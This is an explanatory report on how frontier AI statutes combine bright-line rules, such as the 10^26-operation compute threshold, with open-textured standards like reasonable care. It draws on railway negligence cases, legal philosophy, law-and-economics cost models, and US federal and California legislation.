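# Bright-line rules and open-textured standards in frontier AI law

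## What rules and standards are, and how a frontier AI statute combines them

A bright-line rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before people act, so applying it takes little judgement. An open-textured standard is a command, such as "take reasonable care", whose content somebody settles case by case, usually after people have acted. Speed limits are the usual example. A law against driving faster than 65 miles per hour is a rule, and a police officer needs only a speed reading to apply it. If the law instead forbids driving faster than is reasonable, it is a standard, and the officer and later the judge have to consider the rain, the traffic and the bend ahead. Legislators face the same choice when they write laws for the most advanced AI models. They can name a quantity in advance, such as the amount of computation that goes into a model, or they can tell developers to be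 careful and leave a court or an agency to decide later what careful meant.

Both forms have drawbacks. The 65 limit prohibits a driver from doing 70 on a dry, empty road, even though he endangers nobody. Lawyers call this over-inclusion, which means covering conduct that the law's purpose gives no reason to cover. The same limit allows a driver to do a dangerous 60 in thick fog, which is under-inclusion. A reasonable-speed law can in principle treat both drivers correctly, but neither can be sure beforehand what a judge will decide, and two judges may decide differently.

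### Two accidents at railway crossings

American lawyers often illustrate the distinction with two Supreme Court decisions about trucks and trains. In the first, Nathan Goodman drove onto a crossing in daylight, and a train going at least sixty miles an hour killed him. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, but by his widow's account a railway building blocked his view up the line until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. She sued the railway and won a verdict, although it argued that his own carelessness had caused his death. According to the Court's official report of the case, her lawyers argued that he had about a second and a half to act, and that no fixed standard could settle what every driver at every crossing ought to do.

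Justice Holmes (1927), in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, thought one could. A driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near "must stop and get out of his vehicle", and one who relies on having heard nothing does so at his own risk. Holmes accepted that juries generally decide what due care requires, but where the answer is clear he wanted courts to lay it down "once for all". (He called the thing he was laying down a "standard of conduct". In the vocabulary of later writers it is a rule, because a driver can know its content before reaching the track.)

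The *Goodman* rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, came to a crossing with four tracks, looked north and saw a string of standing box cars. He listened, heard neither bell nor whistle, and drove over the first track. A passenger train hit him on the second. The trial judge ordered a verdict for the railway, and the appeal court upheld it, relying on *Goodman*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). Justice Benjamin Cardozo's opinion explained why getting out to look might not have helped Pokora. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so a driver who walks forward, sees an empty track and walks back may meet a train that was out of sight when he looked. If Pokora had left the truck on the first track, the railway might have shunted the box cars into it. If he had left it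 at the kerb, the walk back would have taken long enough to make his observation worthless. Cardozo therefore limited *Goodman* and sent the case to a jury to decide whether "reasonable caution" forbade Pokora to go on.

Holmes and Cardozo disagreed less than the textbook contrast suggests. Cardozo agreed that Goodman deserved to lose, since he had eighteen feet of clear space in which the train was plainly visible and failed to look. Cardozo objected to judge-made rules only where courts had "no background of experience" to draw on, because such rules are "artificially developed, and imposed from without". That worry applies with some force to AI. By 1934 people had been crossing railway tracks for a century and Holmes still got the precaution wrong, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI models.

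The train's crew, by contrast, had to follow a rule. An Illinois statute required every locomotive to carry a bell of at least thirty pounds, and required the crew to sound the bell or a whistle from at least eighty rods (a quarter of a mile) before a crossing until they reached it. The law thus applied a rule to the railway and a standard to the driver at the same crossing, which was not unusual.

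### Open texture

Applying a rule takes less judgement than applying a standard, but it still takes some. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart uses the term "open texture" for this feature of general words, which makes a command's application uncertain at some point, however smoothly it works in ordinary cases.

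Hart gives two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the problem. Lawmakers do not know all the future combinations of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. The lawmakers had chosen quiet over buses and motorcycles, but they never weighed quiet against children's toys, so somebody has to make a new decision. A legal system can avoid this by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" permanently, but then it settles future questions, in Hart's phrase, "in advance, but also in the dark".

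Even so, rules and standards still differ. Hart distinguishes conduct that the law controls by a rule with "only a fringe of open texture" from conduct that it controls by a variable standard. He thinks a rule works where one easily identified fact nearly always outweighs the other circumstances. Killing is his crudest example, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and simple to describe. Where many circumstances matter and none dominates, as with precautions against accidents, he thinks lawmakers cannot say in advance which interests should give way. The fringe is also easy to exaggerate. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering legal realists who, he thought, had judged the certainty of law from difficult appeals and so had underestimated how often a legal rule simply applies.

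Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a wartime truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Fuller thought a case is easy only when we can see what the rule is for and that the case falls within that purpose.

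A limit on computation raises both sorts of difficulty. The number is exact, but the words that define what counts toward it can be unclear. If a law counts the operations used to "train" a model, it may be unclear whether that includes a second round of training by another company, or the work of an older model that wrote some of the training text. This is Hart's problem, and a longer definition can reduce it. A weather-forecasting model that took an enormous amount of computation to train would raise the same problem as Fuller's truck. It would exceed the limit on any reading, but a law about catastrophic misuse has little reason to cover it, and refining how operations are counted would not help.

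### Precision, timing and who decides

Arguments about rules and standards often confuse how precise a command is with when its content is fixed and who fixes it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) separates precision from timing. It distinguishes rules from standards only by when they get their content. A rule gets its content *ex ante*, before the regulated conduct, and a standard gets it *ex post*, afterwards. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid releases of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a spill, whether the substance released was hazardous.

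Whether a law is a rule or a standard doesn't settle how precise it is. A rule could list three entries or three thousand, and a standard can be crude in practice. A court applying a standard may consider everything, but Kaplow points out that courts have limited time and money. Tax codes and many safety regulations draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked to work out the right tax or safety regime from scratch.

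Timing is also a matter of degree. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, a bare ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a list of banned substances. The same could happen to a duty of reasonable care in AI development. A detailed testing guide that every judge was likely to follow would give developers most of the advance notice that a rule provides, even though no legislature had voted for it.

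The remaining variable is who fills in the content. Hart describes two techniques for subjects too varied for a legislature to regulate in detail. The legislature can set a vague aim, such as a "safe system" of work, and have a specialised agency turn it into regulations before anyone faces punishment. Or it can leave people to judge for themselves what is reasonable and let a court correct them later. Both techniques start with a vague phrase in the statute, but a regulated company learns what to do before it acts only under the first. Courts can also end up doing the agency's job. Holmes's command to get out and look came too late for Goodman, but it gave every driver after October 1927 advance notice. In AI law, the developer may also fill in the content by writing the document that sets out its own duties.

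### Training compute and the frontier model

Legislators who want to single out the most advanced AI models need a way to identify them. These models are commonly called "frontier models", though each law defines the category differently and some use another term. They are general-purpose models with abilities that their developers may not be able to predict before training or fully know afterwards.

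The measure that legislators reached for first was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (It measures a total amount of work. A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second.) Developers can estimate the total from two things they choose beforehand. A model contains parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes, and it learns from text cut into small pieces called tokens. In a standard design each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore about

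6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold that several American measures use.

Legislators use compute as a measurable proxy for a model's danger, which nobody can measure directly. The Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* why compute looked like a good proxy. Capabilities tend to rise with compute, it is easy to measure and verify, and a developer can tell before training starts whether the law will apply. Parameter count and training data size are also measurable, but compute tracks performance more closely and is hard to manipulate.

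The weakness of a compute threshold is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. As training methods improve, developers can build a very capable model with less compute than the law names, so a fixed threshold becomes under-inclusive. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can also cover modest projects. The Institute uses two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to show how drafting can guard against either error. The May version covered models above a compute threshold *or* with comparable performance, to avoid missing capable models trained with little compute. The final version covered models that were above the threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, to avoid covering inexpensive ones.

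### Four parts of a statute

A statute has separate parts, and its drafters choose whether to write each one as a rule or a standard, so it is usually a mistake to call the whole law one or the other. The scope trigger determines who or what the law covers, and the conduct duty is what those covered must do. A statute normally also has a deadline and a penalty for breach. The invented clause below shows each part in both forms, and either column, read downwards, makes a complete law.

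| Part | Written as a rule | Written as a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scope trigger | A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A developer that trains an exceptionally capable model |
| Conduct duty | shall run the forty tests in the schedule and report the results | shall take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and report its precautions |
| Deadline | at least 30 days before release, | in good time before release, |
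| Penalty | or pay $1 million. | or pay a sum proportionate to the gravity of the breach. |

Each cell can be swapped for its neighbour independently, so one short clause yields sixteen possible laws, and they behave quite differently. With a numerical trigger and a duty of reasonable care, a developer knows when it plans a training run that the law will apply, but may not learn whether its precautions were enough until somebody challenges them. With a vague trigger and the forty tests, it knows exactly what the tests are but cannot be sure that it has to run them, so a cautious company might run them all unnecessarily. Pairing "in good time" with a flat $1 million penalty is harsher still, because the developer owes the full amount for missing a deadline that the law never specified.

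These choices also affect how much a bad proxy matters. The weather model discussed earlier is harmless but exceeds the compute threshold. Under a duty of reasonable care, its developer may have to do very little, because little care is reasonable where there is little danger. Under the rule-form duty, the developer must run all forty tests. An over-inclusive trigger is therefore a smaller problem when the duty can be lighter for less dangerous models. But even a well-drafted duty can't fix an under-inclusive trigger, because it never applies to the dangerous models that the trigger misses.

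Laws also mix rules and standards within a single part. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, defined the models it covered partly by their performance at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", and set a compute threshold to use until the Commerce Department could replace it.

Seven cases test these distinctions, chosen because they fix different parts in advance and leave the rest to different people. The American and European compute thresholds are the clearest numerical triggers, and the proposals to replace them would keep a trigger but use revenue, measured capability or training loss as the proxy. Negligence suits against AI developers instead rest on a duty of reasonable care that has no compute trigger and that courts apply after the harm. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care only where a numerical trigger was met. The laws enacted in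 California, New York and Illinois leave much of the duty's content to the developer's own safety framework. The federal bills of 2026 would give officials a say over individual models, and the federal interventions that year already did. Before turning to these cases, the report considers when it is worth working out a law's content in advance, a question that the railway cases leave open and that Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats as one of cost.

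## When a rule costs less than a standard: the economic theory

Whichever form a law takes, somebody has to work out what it requires. Under a rule, lawmakers do this work once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, each developer does it again whenever it makes a decision that the law might reach, and a court or agency repeats it if a dispute follows. Kaplow built an economic theory on this difference. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to interpret and apply, so much depends on how often people will need to consult the law. (Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner made several of the same points in 1974, as Kaplow acknowledges.)

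### The break-even number

A rule is expensive to write because lawmakers have to match many possible actions to their legal consequences in advance. Before fixing a speed limit, they have to think about wet days, dry days and various speeds. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes the public costs of rules as front-loaded and those of standards as back-loaded. A court applying a rule only has to establish whether the triggering facts are present. Under a standard, it also has to decide the legal consequences of those facts, and usually has to look at more of them. Clear rules should also produce fewer trials, since two sides that expect the same verdict have little reason to pay for one.

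Write W_R for the cost of creating the rule and W_S for the cost of creating the standard. Let r and s be the costs that each regulated act adds under the rule and the standard, and let n be the number of acts. The rule is cheaper when

W_R − W_S < n × (s − r).

In words, the extra cost of writing the rule has to be smaller than the number of acts times the saving on each.

Suppose a detailed rule on testing AI models costs $20 million to write and $0.2 million per model release, while a duty of reasonable care costs $2 million to enact and $1.5 million per release. The per-release figures include the developer's legal advice and the average cost of later disputes. Under the standard, for instance, a developer might spend $1 million on advice and face a 5% chance of a dispute that costs the parties a total of $10 million, which adds $0.5 million on average. The rule costs $18 million more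 to write but saves $1.3 million per release, so it becomes cheaper overall at the fourteenth release (18 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 13.8).

The theory favours rules for common, repetitive conduct such as driving and standards for unusual conduct. Releasing a frontier AI model is unusual in this sense, because few companies do it. But administrative costs matter less as the possible harm grows. If an accident would cost $10 billion, a rule that makes it one percentage point less likely prevents $100 million of expected harm, several times the cost of writing the rule. Drafting costs alone can't settle the choice between rules and standards for catastrophic risks, so much of the theory concerns how each affects behaviour.

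Kaplow's second argument is that people are more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. Under a standard, some will decide that a reliable prediction of how it will be applied is not worth the fee, and will guess. This can also happen under a very complicated rule, although Kaplow thinks that matters less than it may seem. Most drivers would ignore a long set of rules on which roads may carry hazardous substances, because they never carry any. The hauliers who do would learn the rules, and they are the people whose behaviour the rules need to change. High spending on compliance therefore doesn't prove that a law is too complicated, and spending may be low only because nobody has read the law.

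### Rules that go out of date

The fourteen-release result assumes that the rule stays useful. Suppose testing methods change so quickly that lawmakers have to rewrite the rule every two years, at $20 million each time, while the wording of the duty of reasonable care stays the same. The totals over ten years, without discounting later costs, are as follows.

| Releases per year | Rule that lasts ten years | Rule rewritten every two years | Standard |
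|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $32m | $112m | $92m |
| 40 | $100m | $180m | $602m |

At six releases a year, the rule would be much cheaper than the standard if it lasted, but having to rewrite it as it ages makes the standard cheaper. Each version of the rule covers only twelve releases, too few to recover its cost. At 40 releases a year, the rewriting makes little difference. Ignoring the standard's small drafting cost, the number of years a rule must last to pay for itself is $20 million divided by the yearly saving. That comes to about two years and seven months at six releases a year and under five months at 40.

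Korobkin gives a product-safety example of the same problem. A safety device may be too expensive to justify one year and cheap enough to justify the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it would then be wrong, but a standard that requires cost-justified devices would still give the right result. A compute threshold becomes outdated in a similar way, at a rate measured in the next section.

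The example favors rules by assuming that lawmakers update them on time. A legislature may instead leave an obsolete number in force for years. That saves the $20 million, but the law then misses dangerous models and covers harmless ones.

This calculation overstates the cost of a standard by fixing it at $1.5 million per release forever, and it has no comparable bias against rules. Courts can turn a standard into a rule by following earlier decisions. Korobkin imagines a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. If one court finds an unheated apartment uninhabitable and later courts treat that decision as binding, every landlord knows that heating is compulsory. Suppose the first ten releases under the AI standard cost $1.5 million each, and precedent then brings the cost down to $0.2 million. The long-lasting rule would then remain $5 million more expensive, however many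 releases followed. That outcome depends on useful early decisions, which are doubtful where there are few releases and most disputes settle. Precedents about a changing technology can also go out of date.

Technology might make rules cheaper to write. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that as the cost of prediction fell, lawmakers could set a broad aim and have machines turn it into a specific instruction for each situation, such as a speed limit for a particular driver in the current weather. If the predictions were good enough, people would know in advance what the law required, as under a rule, and the requirement would fit their circumstances, as under a standard.

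### Comparing laws of equal detail

Kaplow argues that the errors critics often object to in rules, over-inclusion and under-inclusion, come from simplicity. A compute threshold covers a harmless weather-forecasting model because it depends on only one fact about the model. Lawmakers could exempt models that only forecast the weather, and the law would still be a rule. A judge applying a standard would make the same kind of error if she asked only whether a developer had run the same tests as its competitors.

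It is therefore misleading to compare a one-line rule with a court that weighs everything. The court's detailed investigation costs money, and a detailed rule might achieve the same accuracy. Comparing a detailed rule with a cursory court review is also misleading, because it can favour the standard on cost. Suppose a cursory review cuts the cost of the standard from $1.5 million to $0.5 million per release. The standard then stays cheaper than the detailed $20 million rule until the sixtieth release. But an equally crude rule might cost only $5 million to write and would break even at the tenth.

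Kaplow's analysis supports more detailed law where the harm from different acts varies widely and the relevant facts take little time or money to learn. Frontier AI easily meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet because finding out what a model can do may take months of testing.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver offers three tests for the wording of a law. Its words should have clear and generally accepted meanings (transparency). People should be able to apply the law to real situations without excessive effort (accessibility). And it should produce the behaviour the policymaker wants (congruence).

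Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants a pilot to stop flying when the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. One version of the law grounds every pilot at sixty, as the American aviation regulator had done since 1959. This rule is transparent, but it grounds healthy pilots and lets some dangerous younger ones fly. A second version bans any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". It looks close to the policymaker's aim, but people will disagree about what it means. A third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. It may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but the tables are laborious to use.

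Compromises do not remove the problem. Diver considers keeping the age limit but exempting fit pilots over sixty, which requires a definition of "fit." "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A requirement to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying, and the medical tables are as laborious as before. Adding a list of factors to the second version helps less than drafters may hope, since a pilot who knows that age, alertness and experience all count still doesn't know how much each counts.

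Diver also warns against judging a law by its wording alone. If every pilot and inspector understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over sixty", the first two versions would be equally transparent. One could measure these qualities by giving people hypothetical cases. Agreement among their answers would indicate transparency, agreement with the policymaker's intended answers would indicate congruence, and the time they took would indicate accessibility. Even without an experiment, one can see how the main options for AI would score, because a limit of 10^26 operations resembles the age limit, reasonable care resembles the unreasonable-risk test, and a long battery of capability tests resembles the medical tables.

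### How much care an uncertain standard produces

A vague duty might make developers too cautious, since they cannot be sure what will satisfy a court, or not cautious enough, since they might get away with very little. Both can happen. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, set out a model that shows when each effect is stronger. (Later writers usually cite the article by Craswell and Calfee (1986), *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.)

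In a version of the model written in terms of care, a firm spends an amount x on precautions. L(x) is the expected harm, meaning the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. P(x) is the chance that a court will find the firm's precautions inadequate. Both fall as x rises. The firm chooses x to minimise

x + P(x) × L(x).

Society would prefer the x that minimises x + L(x), because somebody bears the harm whether or not a court makes the firm pay. (Courts make a similar comparison under the Hand formula, an economic test of negligence that weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it prevents.)

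The next table gives invented figures for one release, in millions of dollars. Spending $10 million on care is best for society because it minimizes the total of care and harm. The last three columns give the firm's own expected cost. In the first of these, everyone knows that courts require exactly $10 million of care. In the other two, the firm knows only the chance of liability at each level of care, shown in brackets.

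| Spending on care | Expected harm | Care plus harm | Firm's cost, known standard | Firm's cost, moderate uncertainty | Firm's cost, wide uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 (100%) | 12.3 (60%) |
| 8 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 14.8 (90%) | **12.1** (55%) |
| 10 | 5.0 | **15.0** | **10.0** | 12.5 (50%) | 12.5 (50%) |
| 12 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 12.0 | **12.2** (5%) | 13.6 (45%) |
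| 14 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 14.0 (0%) | 15.0 (40%) |

With a known standard, the firm spends the efficient $10 million on precautions. Under moderate uncertainty it spends $12 million, largely to shift the loss onto someone else. The extra $2 million reduces its expected liability by about $2.3 million, mostly because its chance of losing in court falls from 50% to 5%. If that chance had stayed at 50%, the same precautions would have saved the firm only $0.75 million.

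Under wide uncertainty, the firm spends only $8 million on care. Courts are then so unpredictable that they often hold careful developers liable and clear careless ones. Cutting spending on care from $10 million to $8 million therefore raises the chance of liability by only five percentage points. This increases expected liability by $1.6 million, which is less than the $2 million saved.

The general condition follows from a little calculus. The slope of the firm's cost is

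1 + P(x) × L′(x) + P′(x) × L(x).

At the socially best level of care, another dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so L′(x) = −1. The slope there becomes

[1 − P(x)] − |P′(x)| × L(x).

The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability and pushes the firm towards too little care. The second pushes the other way and reflects how quickly extra care reduces the chance of liability. When the second term is larger, the firm takes too much care. P changes quickly around a given level of care when moderate uncertainty concentrates the possible standards there, and more slowly when wide uncertainty spreads them out.

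The effect of uncertainty also depends on how courts calculate damages. In the table, a firm that falls slightly short of the required care pays for the whole accident. Calfee and Craswell compare this with a court that charges only for the additional harm caused by the shortfall. A firm that falls slightly short then pays almost nothing, so it has no incentive to take excessive care, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care.

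The same analysis undermines the common recommendation to multiply damages by one over the probability of punishment, which would double them if the chance of liability were 50%. Under moderate uncertainty, the firm is already too careful, and reducing damages by a fifth would bring it back to $10 million. Under wide uncertainty, damages would need to rise, but only by half. A legislature therefore needs to know how vague a standard is before it can set the penalty sensibly.

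Calfee and Craswell assume that the firm is indifferent to risk and estimates the probabilities correctly. Korobkin drops the assumption of perfect rationality and, drawing on research in psychology, argues that several common biases may affect rules and standards differently. One is self-serving bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence in one's own favour. A standard leaves more room for this bias than a number does, so a developer may honestly believe that courts will demand less than they do. In the moderate case, a developer that underestimates the whole range of possible standards by $2 million will spend $10 million. That happens to be the efficient amount, but a court will still find the developer liable half the time.

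Because of hindsight bias, warning signs look more obvious after an accident than they did before, and a court may conclude that a reasonable developer would have noticed them. Lawmakers who set the required precautions before the accident could not have made that mistake about it. But Korobkin also discusses bounded rationality, the limits on people's time and ability to process information, and drafting a long technical rule takes a great deal of both.

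Korobkin also argues that legal form can change what people feel entitled to and how well the law signals a community's norms. A developer that has been free for years to train below a published threshold may come to see that freedom as an entitlement, and resist a lower threshold more strongly than if it had been set at the outset. These effects are reasons to adjust the economic model, but they don't all favour the same form, and how large they are in AI development is unknown.

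### When only the developer knows its costs

The analysis so far has assumed that the regulator knows how much care is worth taking, but a developer may know much better than the government what a precaution would cost. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows how a standard can reveal some of that information.

Their main example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks should hold. Extra capital makes the financial system safer, but it costs some banks more than others, and only each bank knows its own cost. The regulator has to set the same requirement for all of them. With a rule, it must decide based on its initial beliefs. In an invented version of the problem, a precaution is worth $10 million to the public and costs $4 million at a low-cost firm and $14 million at a high-cost one. Requiring it makes sense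 only if the regulator thinks more than 40% of firms have low costs.

With a standard, the regulator announces that firms must take due care, watches what they do and then decides what due care requires. If many firms adopt a precaution early, it is probably cheap. But firms that overestimate what the regulator will require waste money, and firms that underestimate it have to make changes later, often at greater expense. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that standards become more attractive as regulators know less about costs, and generally less attractive as late changes become more expensive.

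The number of firms matters too. One small bank among hundreds can't influence the regulator's conclusions, so it has no reason to pretend, but a dominant firm does. Suppose a safeguard is worth $10 million and would cost a developer $4 million to add during training but $11 million to add afterwards. If the developer waits, the regulator will find that the safeguard costs more than it is worth and won't require it. The developer can predict this, so it waits. A rule announced before training would have secured the safeguard and a net benefit of $6 million.

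This is a serious difficulty for standards in frontier AI, where a few large companies account for most of the relevant conduct and some precautions are hard to add to a finished model. But it is not decisive. Kotowski and colleagues find that regulators can often learn something valuable even from firms that behave strategically, and a rule based on a bad estimate of costs may do more damage than the firms' strategic behavior.

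### Harm larger than the developer's assets

Even a perfectly predictable court cannot collect money that a company doesn't have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot fully pay what it legally owes. A wealthy firm can be judgment proof if an accident costs more than the firm's assets and liability insurance combined.

Limited assets can greatly weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions. Imagine a developer worth $1 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A $20 million precaution would reduce that chance to 1.5%, preventing $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose no more than $1 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $5 million. It will not buy the precaution even if a court would certainly hold it liable for the damage. A richer company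 has more to lose, but its incentive is also too weak when the possible harm exceeds its assets.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between liability lawsuits after an accident and safety regulation before it. Liability is weaker if the responsible party cannot pay or if nobody sues it. Both problems seem likely in some AI disasters, where victims might struggle to trace the harm to a particular model. The other two considerations are administrative costs and whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risks. When developers understand the risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage of letting them choose the precautions.

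None of these considerations alone settles the choice. The companion model, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows why combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because their information is imperfect, and liability gives weak incentives because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Regulation can ensure a minimum level of care, and the prospect of damages can encourage a developer to take more care when it knows the minimum is too low.

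Joint use raises the question of whether a company that follows the regulations but still causes harm should be liable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that compliance should sometimes protect it from liability completely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. They reason that courts make errors, and that the risk of error discourages firms from entering a market or innovating, even when society would gain more than the firm from the innovation. Complete protection would be hard to justify for catastrophic AI risks that regulators had not anticipated, because it would remove the developer's financial reason to act on information the regulator lacked.

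Shavell's argument supports acting before harm occurs, but that doesn't require a bright-line rule. An inspector can apply a standard such as "adequate precautions" after a company has trained a model and before anyone uses it. This is still a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the inspector decides what it requires after the company has acted, but it can work without victims collecting damages. This matters for frontier AI because it might combine early intervention with judgement about individual models.

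### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose something close to this in *From Principles to Rules*. They want governments to begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. In the meantime, regulators and independent experts would watch developers closely. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Officials might even work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would also urgently need to build their own expertise.

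The proposal rests on seven conditions:

- the risks are changing and people understand them poorly;
- many safety practices are still immature;
- developers are in the best position to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can nevertheless judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules;
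- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions fail. In particular, they would favour it if adequate safety measures existed and officials could specify them, if people outside the companies could innovate equally well, or if legal certainty were a main aim of the policy.

The cost theory strongly supports the first two conditions. Immature practices make a rule expensive to write, and rapid change soon makes it outdated. Only a few releases would share the expense, so this is close to the case of six releases a year, in which the standard cost less. The conditions about who has the knowledge fit the model of private costs, but that model also reveals a weakness in the proposal. If a few large developers know that their current practices will influence the later rules, each has a reason to do less now.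 Schuett and colleagues recognise that industry may capture the regulator. Inspections during development would help with the more specific problem of developers delaying safeguards, because an official who sees early that a safeguard is missing can demand it while it is still cheap to add.

The last condition is weaker than it looks. Schuett and colleagues point out that frontier developers are large companies with millions of customers, which can handle more uncertainty than a small firm could. They can probably survive an unexpected penalty. But the firm in Calfee and Craswell's model is indifferent to risk, and it still chooses the wrong amount of care. Developers need to be able to predict that better precautions will get a better decision, which makes the regulator's expertise essential. An agency that cannot tell a strong safety case from a weak one will make erratic decisions, creating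 the wide uncertainty that leads firms to spend too little on precautions. It would therefore be risky to enact the principles several years before hiring the experts.

Schuett and colleagues concede that the difference between developers' incentives and the public interest is not a clear reason to prefer either rules or principles. Companies may exploit the freedom a principle gives them, or follow the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose.

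They also distinguish between safety duties. They think rules on what information developers must report can already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Requirements for reporting ordinary software vulnerabilities can borrow from established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Duties to test models for dangerous capabilities and to prevent misuse should stay more abstract, since the best methods differ between models and change over time. Security requirements fall somewhere in between. This approach makes sense under Kaplow's theory, because the cost of writing a rule and how long it stays useful can differ greatly between parts of the same statute.

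American nuclear regulation developed largely in the opposite order. Schuett and colleagues describe it as starting with concrete rules and later adopting a more principle-based approach. The nuclear regulator had in-house experts who could write those early rules, whereas Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators do not yet have comparable expertise. This history suggests that regulators of a new technology do not always need to start with principles, and that the need depends on who has the knowledge.

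The theory can also be used to estimate roughly when to change from principles to rules. In the example with six releases a year and a two-year rule, the rule saves $15.6 million over its life, which is less than the $20 million it costs to write. If the regulator learns enough from several years of close oversight to write it for $8 million, the rule becomes worth having, even though the technology is changing as fast as before. But if the pace of change has increased and each version lasts only one year, the saving falls to $7.8 million and the standard remains slightly cheaper.

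## The 10^26-operation threshold in United States law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the figure of 10^26 operations into American law in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models" and gave two definitions of the term. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the broad definition relied on subjective evaluations of a model. It covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding software vulnerabilities. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing those abilities.

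A company could hardly tell from this whether it had to file a report, especially before training, when the model had no abilities to assess. The order therefore instructed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until then, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators continued to use the 10^26 threshold.

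Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the most capable models at the time had taken 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold would need at least twice as much compute as any before it, and its abilities would be hard to predict. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation objects that definitions of this kind have no strong technical basis. That is a fair criticism of 10^26 as a measure of danger. It is a weaker objection to a reporting threshold meant to alert officials to models larger than any before, though the threshold no longer serves that purpose once such models are common.

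### The number spreads to three states

Under California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, a "foundation model" counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or floating-point ones, according to the text reproduced by the California Department of Technology. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train such a model, but most of the law's duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

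The words "foundation model" narrow the category further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), lists three requirements: a broad training data set, a design aimed at general output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. The weather-forecasting model imagined earlier would have met the executive order's placeholder, which covered "any model", but it would fall outside California's law. A model trained only on DNA would probably fall outside it too, although the placeholder set a threshold a thousand times lower for such models. California thus avoided one kind of over-inclusion by adding open-textured words to its numerical threshold, but it gave up a specific protection against biological risks.

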